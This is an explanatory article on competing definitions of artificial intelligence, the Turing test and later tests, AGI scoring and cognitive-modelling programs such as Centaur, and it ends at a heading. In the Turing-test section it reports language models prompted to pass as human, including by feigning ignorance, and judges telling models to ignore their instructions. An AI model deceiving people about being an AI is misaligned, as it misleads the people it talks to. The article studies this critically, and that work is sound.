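# Human-like or rational: what artificial intelligence should aim at, and what makes it human-centred

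## Four ways to define artificial intelligence, and two meanings of "human-centred"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines able to do things people usually associate with minds, such as reasoning, learning, planning and using language. The term also refers to the machines themselves. It dates from 1955, when John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College on the conjecture that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence if it was described precisely enough.

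Researchers have never agreed on one definition of artificial intelligence. Some judge a machine by whether it thinks or behaves like people. Others judge it against an ideal, by whether it does what best achieves its goals. A machine that makes typically human mistakes may be a success by the first standard, but those mistakes are faults by the second.

### The grid

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* sorts the definitions in eight earlier textbooks by whether they concern thinking or acting, and by whether they judge a system against people or against an ideal. They call the ideal rationality, which loosely means doing the right thing given what the system knows. These two distinctions give four categories. Four of the textbooks, by John Haugeland (1985), Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott (1985), Ray Kurzweil (1990) and David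 Poole and colleagues (1998), supply one definition for each category.

| | Humanly | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Haugeland: "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense" | Charniak and McDermott: "the study of mental faculties through the use of computational models" |
| **Acting** | Kurzweil: "machines that perform functions that require intelligence when performed by people" | Poole and colleagues: "the study of the design of intelligent agents" |

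Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, explain the four definitions in plainer words. A machine that thinks humanly imitates human cognition. A machine that acts humanly does what a person does, but may do it through a quite different process, such as following hard-wired rules. A machine that thinks rationally reasons correctly from given assumptions, by deductive logic or statistical inference. A machine that acts rationally accomplishes its specified tasks, though its methods can look strange to us.

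The last cell has dominated the field's history. Its central idea is the rational agent, a system that picks the action expected to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived. Someone other than the agent sets that measure and so decides what counts as doing well.

The boundaries between the grid's cells are not sharp. Daily Philosophy's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* points out that Haugeland shares a cell with Richard Bellman, who in 1978 defined AI as the automation of activities we associate with human thinking, such as decision-making. A machine could meet Bellman's definition by its behaviour alone, whereas Haugeland's requires a real mind. Krafft and colleagues had the same problem when two of them sorted 18 definitions that AI researchers had written for a survey, and at first agreed on only 56% of them.

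Even so, the grid shows that researchers favour rational definitions more than policy documents do. Of those 18 definitions, 72% fell on the rational side. That is a small sample, but in a second survey, 65% of 86 researchers chose a rational-type definition as the best of four examples. Krafft and colleagues examined 40 policy documents, found that 15 did not define AI, and judged that 57% of the definitions given compared machines with people.

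They worried that definitions based on likeness to humans fit future machines best, and so draw regulators' attention away from systems already in use, such as licence-plate readers. That worry was fair in 2019, but it is somewhat weaker now because language models (systems trained to predict text, usually trained further on ratings or on success at tasks) hold conversations that lead people to compare them with humans.

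US law defines AI to include both human-like and rational systems. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces the list from the defence law for 2019, which includes systems "designed to think or act like a human" and, as a separate item, systems "designed to act rationally". In 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, told federal agencies to use this definition. It excluded systems that run only on human-defined rules, but said that no system is too simple to count.

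### Reporting usage and setting a goal

People can apply the word "AI" fairly consistently without agreeing on what it means. Krafft and colleagues began their first survey, which produced the 18 written definitions, by showing 98 researchers six technologies without defining AI. Of them, 93% agreed at least somewhat that the voice assistant Siri was based on AI, 80% agreed about licence-plate readers, and nobody agreed about binoculars. Only the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, split them, with 60% agreeing that it was based on AI.

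A dictionary definition reports usage of this sort. Merriam-Webster's children's dictionary defines *artificial intelligence* as "the power of a machine to imitate intelligent human behavior". This definition belongs in the "acting humanly" cell, in the column that most of the surveyed researchers did not choose, so a definition based on usage also depends on whose usage is being reported.

A working definition states how a researcher intends to use the term, and so fixes what a project is trying to build. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the point that a definition influences the path of the research. Wang accepts "what AI researchers have been doing" as a dictionary definition of AI, which is good enough for a journal editor deciding whether a submission is in scope. It would be useless as a working definition, since researchers have been doing many incompatible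 things. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a reply to Wang, similarly distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking definitions, and notes that the two can come to differ in any science. Physicists, for example, first conceived of atoms as indivisible and later found that they are not.

"That is not what the word means" is a good objection to a dictionary definition but a weak one to a working definition, which has to pass other tests. Wang borrows four from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness for research, and simplicity. The similarity test rules out a definition of intelligence that an ordinary person fails, one that makes animal or machine intelligence impossible because only humans could meet it, and one so broad that it covers every sorting program. The four tests often conflict, and Wang concedes that each researcher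 weighs them subjectively.

### Human-like and human-level

Much of the confusion about the "humanly" column comes from two similar terms, "human-like" and "human-level". Human-like AI resembles people in how it thinks or behaves, including their mistakes, while human-level AI performs as well as people, by whatever means. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) call the two logically independent in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, where "human-like" refers specifically to thinking processes. It is easy to find one without the other.

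A noughts-and-crosses program can work through every possible continuation of the game before each move. The nine squares can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer does this quickly and never loses. The program plays at least as well as any person, but people don't choose their moves this way, so it is human-level at this one task without being human-like.

The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built around 1960, was human-like by design but nowhere near human level as a general solver of problems. Newell and Simon cared less about whether the program got the right answer than about whether its reasoning steps followed the same order as those of people working on the same problems. Wang lists it among the ambitious early projects that never reached their declared goal.

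Given this distinction, Kurzweil's definition seems out of place in the "acting humanly" cell. It mentions people only to identify the tasks, which are those that *we* would need intelligence to do. The machine need not do them our way or fail where we fail. Marvin Minsky gave nearly the same definition in 1968, "making machines do things that would require intelligence if done by men", and Rapaport remarks that deleting the last four words would lose nothing but the reference to people. The cell therefore contains two different aims, matching people's results and resembling people. An engineer may want only the results, but a psychologist who writes a program as a theory of human thought needs it to resemble people, including in the errors they make.

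### Which parts have to match

To make such differences exact, Wang describes any agent, human or machine, by three sequences over a stretch of time: the percepts it takes in (*P*), its internal states (*S*) and its actions (*A*). A human is then a triple H = ⟨Pʰ, Sʰ, Aʰ⟩ and a computer a triple C = ⟨Pᶜ, Sᶜ, Aᶜ⟩, with raised letters showing whose sequence each one is. A working definition of AI states what it takes for C to be similar to H, written C ≈ H. Wang finds five main ways to define this similarity. Small letters in the table stand for a single percept or action at some moment *i* or *j*.

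| Type | What has to match | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Pᶜ ≈ Pʰ, Sᶜ ≈ Sʰ, Aᶜ ≈ Aʰ | Simulating the brain |
| Behaviour | Pᶜ ≈ Pʰ, Aᶜ ≈ Aʰ | Passing for a person in conversation |
| Capability | pᵢᶜ ≈ pⱼʰ, aᵢᶜ ≈ aⱼʰ for some *i*, *j* | Solving problems that people solve |
| Function | aᵢᶜ = fᶜ(pᵢᶜ), aⱼʰ = fʰ(pⱼʰ), fᶜ ≈ fʰ | Building one faculty, such as planning |
| Principle | Aᶜ = Fᶜ(Pᶜ), Aʰ = Fʰ(Pʰ), Fᶜ ≈ Fʰ | Making the best decision that experience allows |

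In the last two rows, the rule that leads from percepts to actions has to match, but the percepts and actions themselves can differ. A function *f* maps a single problem to a single solution, while a principle *F* maps the agent's whole history of percepts to its whole history of actions.

A pocket calculator shows how these definitions differ. If a calculator and a person are both given 17 × 24 and both answer 408, the calculator matches the person in capability on that problem, and in function as far as multiplication goes. It doesn't match in behaviour, because a person takes longer, sometimes makes mistakes, and can do a great deal besides arithmetic. It obviously differs in structure. It also differs in principle, because people learn, while the calculator handles its thousandth problem exactly as it handled its first.

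Wang objects that the capability type is too broad unless someone specifies which problems need intelligence. It includes the calculator, which most people would not call intelligent. The usual specification is problems that only a human mind can solve, but a problem no longer qualifies once a machine solves it. AI then becomes, in a saying that Wang quotes, "whatever hasn't been done yet".

Wang argues that the structure and behaviour types have the opposite fault of being too closely tied to people. Human behaviour depends on human bodies and cultures as well as on intelligence, so an intelligent extraterrestrial would fail the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. Wang draws a comparison with flight, where "to fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both legitimate engineering goals, but different ones. An engineer who mistakes the first for the second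 will reject good designs because they don't flap their wings. Imitation therefore needs a reason of its own, such as wanting to understand birds by building a mechanical one.

Wang objects that the function type, around which most textbooks arrange their chapters, breaks the field into pieces that do not fit back together. Rapaport replies that mathematics and physics are fragmented too and have done well enough, and that a mind might require only separate modules and a system to coordinate them.

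The principle type is the closest to Russell and Norvig's rational column, and it includes Wang's own definition, which is about adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources. The match is imperfect because all five formulas compare the machine with a human, whereas a rational agent is judged only by its performance measure. If people reason badly in some systematic way, a machine whose Fᶜ closely matches Fʰ will repeat the error, but a machine that maximises its score will not. The principle type and the rational column therefore coincide only to the extent that people make the best decisions their experience allows.

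Wang denies that the five types are parts of one larger whole or different routes to the same result. A perfect simulation of a brain, for example, would not automatically produce human behaviour, which also depends on a body and life experience. A project can pursue several of these aims, but it needs a primary one for when they conflict.

The choice of definition also affects larger debates, such as whether machines can become more intelligent than people. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines more intelligent than any person are possible and perhaps inevitable, because their set keeps growing while ours stays roughly the same. If intelligence is a principle, Wang argues, a machine that implements it may outdo us at particular problems but does not have a higher kind of intelligence. The disagreement is partly about the word, because a machine that outperforms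 everyone matters just as much under either definition.

### Two meanings of "human-centred"

Earlier editions of Russell and Norvig's textbook used the phrase "human-centered approach" for the left-hand column of the grid, the study and imitation of people. They wrote that this approach had to be at least partly an empirical science, because copying human thought requires observing it first. The fourth edition (2020) replaced the phrase with "the pursuit of human-like intelligence".

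By then the older phrase had acquired another meaning, and human-centred AI now usually means AI designed to serve people, extend their abilities and keep them in control. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman describes people "in charge of technology" and says the goal is to "amplify, rather than erode, human agency". Shneiderman, a leading advocate of human-centred AI in this sense, argues against the older ambition of making AI human-like, and calls images of humanoid robots pretending to think archaic and misguided.

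Neither meaning implies the other. A program that imitates a grandchild's voice to defraud a pensioner is human-like but serves only the fraudster. A route planner doesn't reason the way a driver does, but it leaves the driver free to ignore it. Some definitions of the rational kind mention people, but as the source of the goals. A statute in the US federal code, for example, defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Under this definition people set the objectives, but the machine may take over a person's work, check it, or do a part the person cannot do.

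There are therefore two questions. The first is whether AI should be modelled on people or on an ideal. The second is how AI should relate to the people it works with, in particular whether AI and people must share goals and whether their roles should complement or duplicate each other.

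## Acting like a human: the Turing test and its successors

The Turing test is the best-known standard for a machine that acts like a human. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that answering it from the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" would mean taking an opinion poll, which he called absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

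### The imitation game

The game starts without a machine. A man and a woman answer questions from an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same. All three type, so that the interrogator can't tell the man and woman apart by voice.

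Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. This gives the version most people now know, in which a judge questions a machine and a person and has to decide which is the person.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. A machine could therefore fulfil the prediction even if interrogators identified it correctly in most games. He also thought that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

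Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might fail the test while doing something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". A man pretending to be a machine would likewise do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Turing thought this a very strong objection, and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. He was therefore treating success in the test as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so a machine that fails may still think. Wang finds it ironic that the public has widely taken the test as the definition of AI.

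One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34957 to 70764. After a pause of about 30 seconds, the answer given is 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column into the hundreds produces exactly Turing's figure. He doesn't comment on the mistake, so it may be his own slip, but it fits his later argument that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, so that "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic wouldn't expose it.

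A calculator that returned 105621 would be faulty, but that answer is a good move in the imitation game. A rational agent would give it too if its performance measure rewarded passing for a person. Human-like mistakes can therefore come from a machine's objective, without any human-like process.

### A three-party test of language models

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (PNAS, May 2026; preprint 2025), Jones and Bergen reported that language models had passed the three-party game, which no machine had done before. Earlier experiments had mostly used a simpler version in which the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. A judge in that version can call every witness human. In the three-party game, the judge talks to both a person and a machine and must choose which is human, so each has a 50% chance of being chosen if the judge guesses.

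Jones and Bergen ran the test with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged text messages with the human and machine witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human and gave a reason. This produced 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

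The main AI witnesses were GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, from Meta. The experimenters tested each with two prompts, which are written instructions for how a model should behave. The shorter prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news. The "persona" prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As controls, the experimenters used an older model, GPT-4o, with the short prompt, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. They delayed every AI message according to its length, much as Turing's witness pauses before answering an addition problem.

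The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human.

| AI witness | Overall | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa, persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa, no persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

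A system passes if interrogators cannot pick out the real person more often than by guessing. Careless judges would also produce a win rate of 50%, but these interrogators could tell a difference, since they picked the real person over the control, ELIZA, in 77% of games. Both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person significantly more often than chance, which is more than passing requires. Without the persona, both main models clearly failed with the undergraduates. Their overall win rates of 38% and 36% would still have fulfilled Turing's prediction, which required only 30%. That threshold was never demanding, since ELIZA came within seven points of it.

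Jones and Bergen argue that the models' dependence on a prompt does not undermine the result, since every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train the same behaviour into a model directly. They still think the failures without a persona are significant. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so.

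Because five minutes is short, the experimenters repeated the test with 205 new people from Prolific and conversations of exactly fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA. GPT-5's lead over the real people was only marginally significant. LLaMa's win rate was nine percentage points lower than in the five-minute games on Prolific, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little. They still did no better than guessing.

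### What the judges relied on

Turing imagined interrogators asking about sonnets, sums and chess. Only 12% of the five-minute games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They most often explained their choices by citing a witness's style of language, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation.

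Interrogators were least successful when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that models imitate such answers easily because their training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or told the model to ignore its instructions. Both methods were rare, though, and the people who used them may have been better judges to begin with.

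Ignorance was one of the most reliable signs of a human. Judges were more often right when they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something "that any AI should know". Answering every question well reveals that a witness is a language model, so to pass, a model has to feign ignorance of things most people don't know. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

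For these reasons Jones and Bergen read the test as a measure of human-likeness more than of intelligence. More exactly, it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person rather than their idea of an AI. That explains how interrogators could judge GPT-4.5 human more often than they did real people. People vary in how closely they fit the stereotype, and the human witnesses had not been told, as GPT-4.5 had, to play a nineteen-year-old who uses slang. With the same coaching they might have done equally well.

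Jones and Bergen also say the test measures "substitutability", or whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. This matters whether or not the machine thinks, because a successful stand-in could defraud people or take over work that consists of short conversations. Their evidence covers only models replacing strangers, in text, for at most fifteen minutes. The undergraduates, who shared a campus and its slang with the human witnesses, did better against every AI witness than the Prolific group did, but GPT-4.5 with the persona still fooled them most of the time.

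### Too easy, too hard, too human

Critics who find the test too easy point out that people readily see a mind in simple programs, which is called the ELIZA effect. Jones and Bergen partly agree, since ELIZA won 23% of its games. They reply that a machine in the three-party test has to seem more human than half of the people it faces, so it cannot succeed by simple tricks alone. This reply is not convincing, because a trick of style may be enough if judges decide by style and the human witnesses give no thought to theirs. Using better judges would address the objection more directly, and Jones and Bergen propose trying experts, cash incentives, practice with feedback and conversations lasting hours.

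Other critics find the test too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the human only has to be honest. The test is also too specific to humans, since an intelligent extraterrestrial, to use Wang's example, would fail it. Turing's answer to both objections is that passing is a sufficient condition for intelligence but not a necessary one, so a machine that fails may still be intelligent. This answer works if the test serves only as evidence, but it helps less if engineers adopt the test as their goal, because they will then spend effort on imitating human typing delays and arithmetic mistakes. According to Wang, few AI projects have tried to make machines pass for human, and some researchers consider the test a distraction or even harmful.

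Cohen, in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (2005), reports another complaint, that the test depends too much on language and has too little to do with the physical world. Turing regarded this as an advantage because he wanted to separate intellectual from physical abilities. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty contests, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

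The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. The same would be true of other people, yet we politely assume that they think. He compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. His imagined witness defends the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" against a proposed change to "a winter's day", because nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing's answer to Jefferson is good, but it depends on interrogators examining the witness, and most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators chatted instead.

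Finally, the test rewards deception. Jones, quoted by UC San Diego, calls it "a game about lying for the models". Measuring the ability to deceive is still useful because that ability is dangerous. This justifies running the test but not building products to pass it. Rules that require chatbots to identify themselves forbid them from passing as human in daily life, which is the behaviour the test rewards.

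### Tests of what a machine can get done

Turing used resemblance to people as evidence of human-level intellect. Several later proposals test for that level directly. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes a 2005 passage in which Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. Nilsson's sample of jobs included receptionist, computer programmer, roofer's helper, home health aide, paralegal and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to call the test far too difficult, and answered that human-level AI could hardly mean anything else, since "humans do all of those things".

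The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) proposes giving machines a vocational exam for each important job, and admits that probably no single person could pass them all. Humans do these jobs collectively, so a machine that passed every exam would match a whole workforce and be well above the level of any one worker. Wang's objection to definitions by capability applies here too, since the test doesn't explain why these particular jobs need intelligence.

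Other tests set a single task. MIRI describes a "coffee test", in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and works out how to make coffee, and a "robot college student test", in which a robot earns a university degree the way human students do. Suleyman, in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposes giving an AI $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on a retail website. A machine can pass any of these tests without pretending to be human. But making money is a doubtful sign of general ability, because a narrow technology can do it too.

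### Scoring machines against an educated adult

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people at tasks in general instead of at one task. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They deliberately use a single adult as the standard, and distinguish this human-level AI from "economy-level" AI, which would need the specialised skills that Nilsson's test covers.

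*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers had mostly debated general intelligence without reference to the literature on testing people. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on that literature by deriving ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. Models earn points through specific tests. For example, a model gets the full 2% for science if it achieves the top mark in American advanced school examinations in two of physics, chemistry and biology.

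| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

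These scores no longer describe the best models, but their unevenness shows a difficulty with the method. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that tests for people are designed on the assumption that whoever takes them has the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner can assume that a student with full marks in mathematics can remember a story until the next day, but GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories.

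Adding up the ten scores also lets strength in one ability make up for the lack of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means being good enough in every domain, since an extreme weakness in one usually impairs a person as a whole. It compares the results of different ways of averaging the scores. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) is zero because one of the scores is zero.

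*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for being clear about whom it compares machines with and for building on established tests, but points out that it doesn't state whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. This can matter a lot, since the persona prompt alone doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in Jones and Bergen's study.

### Why the target moves

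In 1991 a textbook by Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight defined AI as research into getting computers to do whatever people currently do better than they do. This has the same problem as defining AI by what only human minds can solve, because each success removes a task from the field. Chess, for example, stopped being part of AI when programs beat the best players, although the programs had only improved.

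People also change what they do. José Hernández-Orallo, also writing for the OECD, observes that where AI has had a large impact, human work has shifted to new tasks, such as setting goals for AI systems and monitoring them, rather than disappeared. A test based on the jobs people do now would therefore cover different tasks in twenty years. Nilsson dealt with part of this problem in a later version of the employment test, which MIRI quotes. It requires only that machines be able to do the jobs, whether or not anyone automates them, since many of today's jobs will vanish, as buggy-whip making did.

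The standard for passing the Turing test also changes for a third reason: judges' expectations change. Extensive knowledge would have helped a machine pass in 1950, but now it can reveal that it is a machine.

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AGI has become "a constantly moving goalpost", and they try to fix it in place with their list of abilities. But machines can reach the top of a fixed list while people still disagree about what they have achieved. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that progress is already outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it.

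Changing the goal after a machine reaches it can be fair, since reaching it can show that it was the wrong goal. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s but could do almost nothing else. As MIRI notes, Newell and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. They wrote that there might be a trick to chess, as different from human thinking as the wheel is from the leg, and a machine that used it could play superbly without teaching us anything about how people think.

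## Thinking like a human: programs as models of the mind

A program belongs in the "thinking humanly" cell of Russell and Norvig's grid only if it reaches its answers through the same steps a person does. Giving good answers or succeeding in the imitation game doesn't show that it does. Researchers who write such a program as a theory of the mind run it to get the theory's predictions, then compare them with what people do.

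### Same choices, different steps

Suppose four experts rate two products as good (1) or bad (0), and a shopper knows which experts are most reliable. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategy called take-the-best that the shopper could use to choose. The shopper starts with the most reliable expert's ratings. If they differ, the shopper picks the higher-rated product and stops. If they are the same, the shopper moves on to the next most reliable expert. If no expert rates the products differently, the shopper guesses.

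Another program instead multiplies each product's ratings by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the most reliable expert to the least, adds them up, and picks the product with the higher total. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to represent take-the-best.

If product A's ratings are 1, 0, 0, 0 and product B's are 0, 1, 1, 1, take-the-best chooses A after checking one expert's ratings. The weighted ratings add up to 1 for A and 0.875 for B, so the arithmetic also favours A. Each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights (1 > 0.875, 0.5 > 0.375 and 0.25 > 0.125), so the less reliable experts can never outvote the first one who rates the products differently. The two programs therefore favour the same product in every case.

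If a shopper never makes mistakes, their choices alone can't show which program they are following, no matter how many choices are recorded. The time they take and where they look are evidence, because take-the-best often stops after two ratings, while the arithmetic needs all eight. Mistakes are also evidence, because a shopper who adds up totals a little carelessly should make more mistakes when the totals are 1 and 0.875 than when they are 1 and 0, but both cases are equally easy with take-the-best.

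### Thinking aloud

To study the steps people take to solve a problem, Newell and Simon asked students to talk as they worked on exercises in symbolic logic, and recorded what they said. Each exercise involved turning one string of symbols into another using a fixed list of rules. Newell and Simon then ran the General Problem Solver on the same exercise and compared its printed record with the transcript to see which goals came up, which rules the student and the program considered, and in what order.

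The program worked by means-ends analysis. It compared its current state with its goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce that difference. If it could not yet use the operation, it set a new goal of making the operation usable. Newell and Simon's everyday example was a parent who wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start without a new battery, so the parent's next goal is to get one.

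In a comparison they published in 1961, the program followed much of one student's reasoning. For example, both considered and rejected a rule that would delete half of the expression, because that half contained a symbol they needed. The student later remarked that it would have been better to apply an earlier rule to only one side. The program had no way to look back at a step and judge that another would have been better, so the comparison exposed a gap in the theory that checking the final answer would have missed.

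This evidence has weaknesses. People don't mention everything they think, and having to talk may change how they work. A researcher can also adjust a program until it fits one student's transcript, so a good match is stronger evidence when the same program also fits people and problems it was not written for.

### One set of mechanisms for every task

In 1973 Newell complained that psychology was accumulating separate findings, each with its own small model. He proposed a single theory that would cover many of them. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, name Soar and ACT-R as the most prominent results. Both are cognitive architectures, meaning they specify a fixed set of memories and processes that a researcher must use to model every task. The researcher can change what the simulated person knows but can't invent a new kind of memory whenever the model doesn't match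 an experiment.

Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, stores knowledge as if-then rules. When the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar makes resolving that impasse a new goal, and it saves the solution as a new rule so that the same impasse doesn't recur. ACT-R, which John Anderson developed, also uses if-then rules, and adds equations for memory. In the simplest version, how available a fact is depends on when the person last used it and how often:

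B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Each *t* is the time since one of the *n* past uses, and *d*, usually 0.5, sets how fast memories fade. A use one minute ago adds 1 to the sum, and a use four minutes ago adds 0.5. A higher *B* means faster and more reliable recall, so the equation predicts how long people will take to remember something and when they will fail to remember it.

It also rules out that a fact becomes easier to remember while nobody uses it, because every term shrinks as time passes. Orr and colleagues regard ruling out some outcomes as essential to a theory of the mind, because an experiment can then show that the theory is wrong.

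### Which level has to match

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any system that processes information needs explaining at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. The two shopping programs solve the same problem by different procedures. A computer chip and a person with a pencil could both follow take-the-best, using the same procedure on different machinery.

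Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use an observation by Zenon Pylyshyn to show why a researcher has to choose a level. Any program that gives the right outputs is an adequate model of a person if no restrictions are placed on it, but only another person could meet every possible restriction.

The natural way to judge whether a machine thinks like a human is to compare the procedures they use to solve problems. Solving the same problems is too weak a test, since a calculator and a schoolchild can both multiply. Having the same machinery is more than the claim requires, unless the theory is about the brain itself. Procedures are the hardest of the three to observe, which is why Newell and Simon needed their transcripts.

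### Centaur

Architectures start with a theory of the steps and work out the behaviour, whereas Binz and colleagues started with the behaviour. They built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had rewritten as text. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The experiments include gambling on slot machines with unknown payouts, memorising lists and learning to sort objects into categories.

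The researchers left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. During training, only errors in predicting participants' responses counted, so the model learned to predict what participants did and not how experimenters word their instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor.

The main tests use a score called the negative log-likelihood. For each choice, the model gives a probability *p* to what the person did, and the score is the average of −ln *p*. Lower is better, and a model that gives each of two options a probability of one half scores 0.69. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment, then tested it on the other 10% and on experiments that were not in Psych-101. Scores in different rows of the table are not comparable, because the tasks offer different numbers of options.

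| Test | Centaur | Llama | Older cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar treasure hunt, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine game with three machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's score of 0.44 on new people means that it typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 57% for the older models. This lead was modest, but it held in all but one of the experiments for which there was an older model. Centaur was also better at predicting how long people took to respond.

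The older models had some disadvantages in this comparison. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, whereas here the same settings had to fit everyone. In the game with three slot machines, the older model used settings from a game with two, and its score of 0.98 is only a little better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. Orr and colleagues object that none of the rival models came from a cognitive architecture.

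### The comparison with brain data

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's internal activity could predict brain activity. They used scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the treasure hunt. For every person and brain region, they fitted a separate formula to predict the scans from the model's internal activity, then tested it on scans they had held back. Centaur predicted the scans better than Llama, although nobody had trained it on brain data. The improvement over Llama was much smaller for scans of five people reading sentences, where it was barely significant overall and not significant in any single layer of the model.

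Orr and colleagues answer that a brain and a model doing the same task must both keep track of what is happening in it, and that this alone would produce a correlation. In Marr's terms, the scans would then show that the two solve the same problem, but not whether they use the same procedure or machinery. Da Pelo and colleagues support this reading with experiments on the treasure hunt. Language models that lacked Centaur's training and had only information about how the task works predicted people's choices nearly as well as Centaur did, and also matched the scans closely.

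### Where Centaur behaves unlike people

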